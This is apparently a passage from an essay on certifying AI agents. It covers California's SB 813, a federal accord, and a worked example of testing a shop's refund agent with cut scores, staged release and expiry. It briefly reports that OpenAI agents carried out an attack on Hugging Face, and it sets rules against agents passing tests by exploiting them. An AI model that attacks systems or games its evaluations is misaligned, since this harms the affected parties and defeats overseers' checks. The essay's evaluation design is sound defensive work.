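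Designated organisations could still do more than the law requires. Applicants have to list the benchmarks and methods they would use, and the state has to consider whether they can assess the risks of a system in operation. A designated organisation might therefore offer to test a refund agent. Its report would be a private opinion, which a shop could weigh according to the evidence behind it.

Early versions of SB 813 would have had private organisations certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short, as the older digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the bill at that stage as giving developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. A later version instead presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, though an injured person could try to disprove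 this. Another draft, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have included assessments of AI systems under an "advanced safety standard". The legislature removed all of these provisions. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case.

The legislature was right to remove the immunity. If a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer has a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers that depend on fees have a reason to be lenient. The people harmed by a bad agent would then bear the losses from the certifier's mistake. A certificate of competence without immunity might have been worth keeping, but there is no agreement yet on the tests it would require. BSA, a software industry group, opposed even a later version of the bill as premature and argued that its safeguards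 didn't ensure the verifiers' own competence. BSA represents companies that the audits would affect, but its concern about the verifiers' competence is fair.

Independence is also expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, provided the credits free. METR also used a model from the same family as the attacking agents. A certifier that needs the developer's money and models is in a weak position to refuse a certificate, though this doesn't mean that METR's findings were wrong.

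#### The White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Like the state laws, it concerns how companies run themselves.

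A separate federal scheme examines AI systems for danger, not competence. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). In September the government still hadn't published the framework for these reviews, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to release it. Until the government publishes the framework, outsiders can't tell what it would mean for a system to have been reviewed.

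It makes sense to begin with company process, because an auditor can check today whether a developer followed its own plan, while tests of agents still have many faults. Good process also makes test results more believable, because an auditor may notice that a developer ran ten versions and reported only one. But a shop that reads "independently audited" on a vendor's website learns almost nothing about whether the agent can handle its refunds, and still has to find that out for itself.

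### A certificate for the refund agent

The shop began with 90 passes out of 100 invented requests. A test that could support a certificate would be quite different, starting with the claim it is meant to check.

#### The claim

The head of payments writes down the statement she would sign: "From January to June, this version of the agent may decide refund requests of up to $200 without review. It may refer up to one request in ten to an employee." She attaches a list of the agent's components, including the model version, scaffold, tools and text of the refund policy. She also makes sure she can suspend the agent without asking the vendor.

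#### The cases

The shop gets 2,000 requests a week, so it has about 100,000 real cases from the past year. It draws cases at random, so that both the Christmas rush and the quiet weeks appear, and stops when the agent has decided 1,000 by itself. Testers play the customers, because the original customers were replying to someone other than the agent.

Random cases contain few frauds, so the shop also stages 300 attempts to cheat the agent. Roig's benchmark uses software to fill each of 19 question templates 30 times with new values and files, so an agent can't pass by remembering an answer. The shop can vary names, dates, amounts and order histories in the same way. But 300 attempts from ten templates cover only ten kinds of fraud, so the shop should keep adding templates as its staff encounter new tricks.

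#### The grader and the rules

Before the test, the shop writes down what counts as correct. The agent must reach the right decision, check eligibility before it pays, send the money to the right place, and promise only what the policy allows. Two employees judge each case from the full record, without knowing whether the agent or a colleague handled it, and a third settles disagreements. Before using a language model for some of the grading, the shop should plant faults in correct records and see whether the model finds them.

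The rules also have to cover attempts to game the test. The test runs on a copy of the shop's systems that doesn't contain the graders' decisions, and a pass obtained by exploiting the test counts as a failure. The vendor gets one official attempt. If the agent fails and the vendor resubmits it, the new test uses new cases, and the head of payments sees the earlier result too.

#### The cut score

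Suppose that letting the agent decide a request saves $1.50 of an employee's time, after the cost of spot checks, and that each mistake an employee would have caught costs $60 on average. The shop breaks even if the agent makes such a mistake in 2.5% of cases (1.50 / 60). At the original agent's rate of 10%, the shop would save $3,000 a week but lose $12,000 to these mistakes.

A test can wrongly pass a bad agent or wrongly fail a good one, and the cut score should reflect the cost of each error:

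- A good agent, with mistakes in 1.5% of cases, would save the shop $1,200 a week overall (3,000 − 30 × 60). If the test wrongly fails it and a new test takes two weeks, the shop loses $2,400.
- A bad agent, with mistakes in 4% of cases, would lose $1,800 a week (80 × 60 − 3,000). If the test wrongly passes it and the shop takes four weeks to notice, the shop loses $7,200.

Wrongly passing an agent therefore costs three times as much as wrongly failing one. The shop should approve the agent only if it is at least 75% confident that the agent is good, since 7,200 / (7,200 + 2,400) = 0.75. If it starts out undecided between the two, the test result has to be at least three times as likely from a good agent as from a bad one. With *x* mistakes in 1,000 cases, that ratio is

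(0.015 / 0.04)^*x* × (0.985 / 0.96)^(1000 − *x*)

The ratio is 4.7 at 24 mistakes and 1.7 at 25, so the agent passes if it makes at most 24. A good agent would pass this test about 99% of the time, and a bad one less than 1%. With only 100 cases, the agent could make at most one mistake by the same reasoning, and a good agent would fail 44% of the time. An agent close to the break-even rate could pass or fail by luck even with 1,000 cases, but the shop would gain or lose little by using such an agent.

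The dollar figures are invented, and a real shop would have to estimate its own. If a wrongly refused customer tells her friends, a mistake may cost much more than $60. A rough estimate is still better than picking a round cut score like 90%, because a reader can dispute the $60 and see how the cut score changes.

Fraud needs a separate rule because a good average could hide failures to catch it. The shop might require that the agent pay none of the 300 staged frauds, which would give an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate for similar frauds. If the shop gets ten such attempts a week, it should expect to lose money to them in at most about one week in ten.

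#### Human help

During the test and afterwards, the shop logs every answer, approval and correction a person gives the agent, including any repairs an employee quietly makes to its records. Referrals count neither as correct nor as mistakes, but an agent that refers more than a tenth of its cases fails. If a tester gives the agent help that nobody will give it at work, the case doesn't count towards the 1,000 that the agent decided itself.

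Tabassi and colleagues want logs to record an agent's actions, the alternatives it considered and its reasons, but they warn that too much detail could overwhelm the people who read the logs. For refunds, the shop mainly needs to know which records the agent looked at, what it told the customer, what it paid and who intervened.

#### Release in stages

Because a test can't show how real customers will respond, the shop gives the agent more freedom gradually:

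| Stage | What the agent does | What employees do |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Decides every request, but its decisions have no effect | Handle requests as usual without seeing the agent's decisions |
| Four weeks | Decides one request in ten, chosen at random, up to $50 | Handle the rest, and check all the agent's decisions the next day |
| Four weeks | Decides half of all requests, up to $200 | Handle the rest, and check 200 of the agent's decisions a week |
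| Until the certificate expires | Decides all requests up to $200 | Handle referrals and larger sums, and check 200 decisions a week |

The certificate takes effect only in the last stage. In the middle two stages, the shop assigns requests at random to the agent or an employee, so it can compare their mistakes, and the complaints about them, on similar work.

The weekly checks also need a rule for suspending the agent, or a manager who likes it will explain away each bad week. For example, the shop could suspend the agent if employees find 20 or more mistakes in the 800 decisions they check over four weeks. A good agent would have about a 2% chance of suspension in each four-week period, and a bad one about 99%. The employees should choose the 800 decisions at random, not from complaints.

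#### Expiry

The certificate expires at the end of June even if the agent stays the same, because customers and fraudsters change. It lapses earlier if the shop changes the model, the scaffold, the tools or the $200 limit. A vendor may replace its model without announcing it, so the contract has to fix the version or require notice.

Repeating the whole test after every small change would be wasteful. Bloomfield and colleagues include a template for updates, in which the developer argues that each change is adequate and correctly implemented and deployed. If the shop only corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting, this argument is short, and a few dozen cases can confirm it. If the shop switches to a new model, the developer has little basis for this argument, and the shop should run the full test again.

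All these conditions depend on the shop being able to do without the agent. If the shop dismisses the employees who handled refunds, nobody can take over when the agent fails a check or its certificate expires. The head of payments would then be under pressure to renew the certificate whatever the results. The shop should keep enough trained people to handle 2,000 requests a week for as long as a new test takes, and count their wages as a cost of using the agent.
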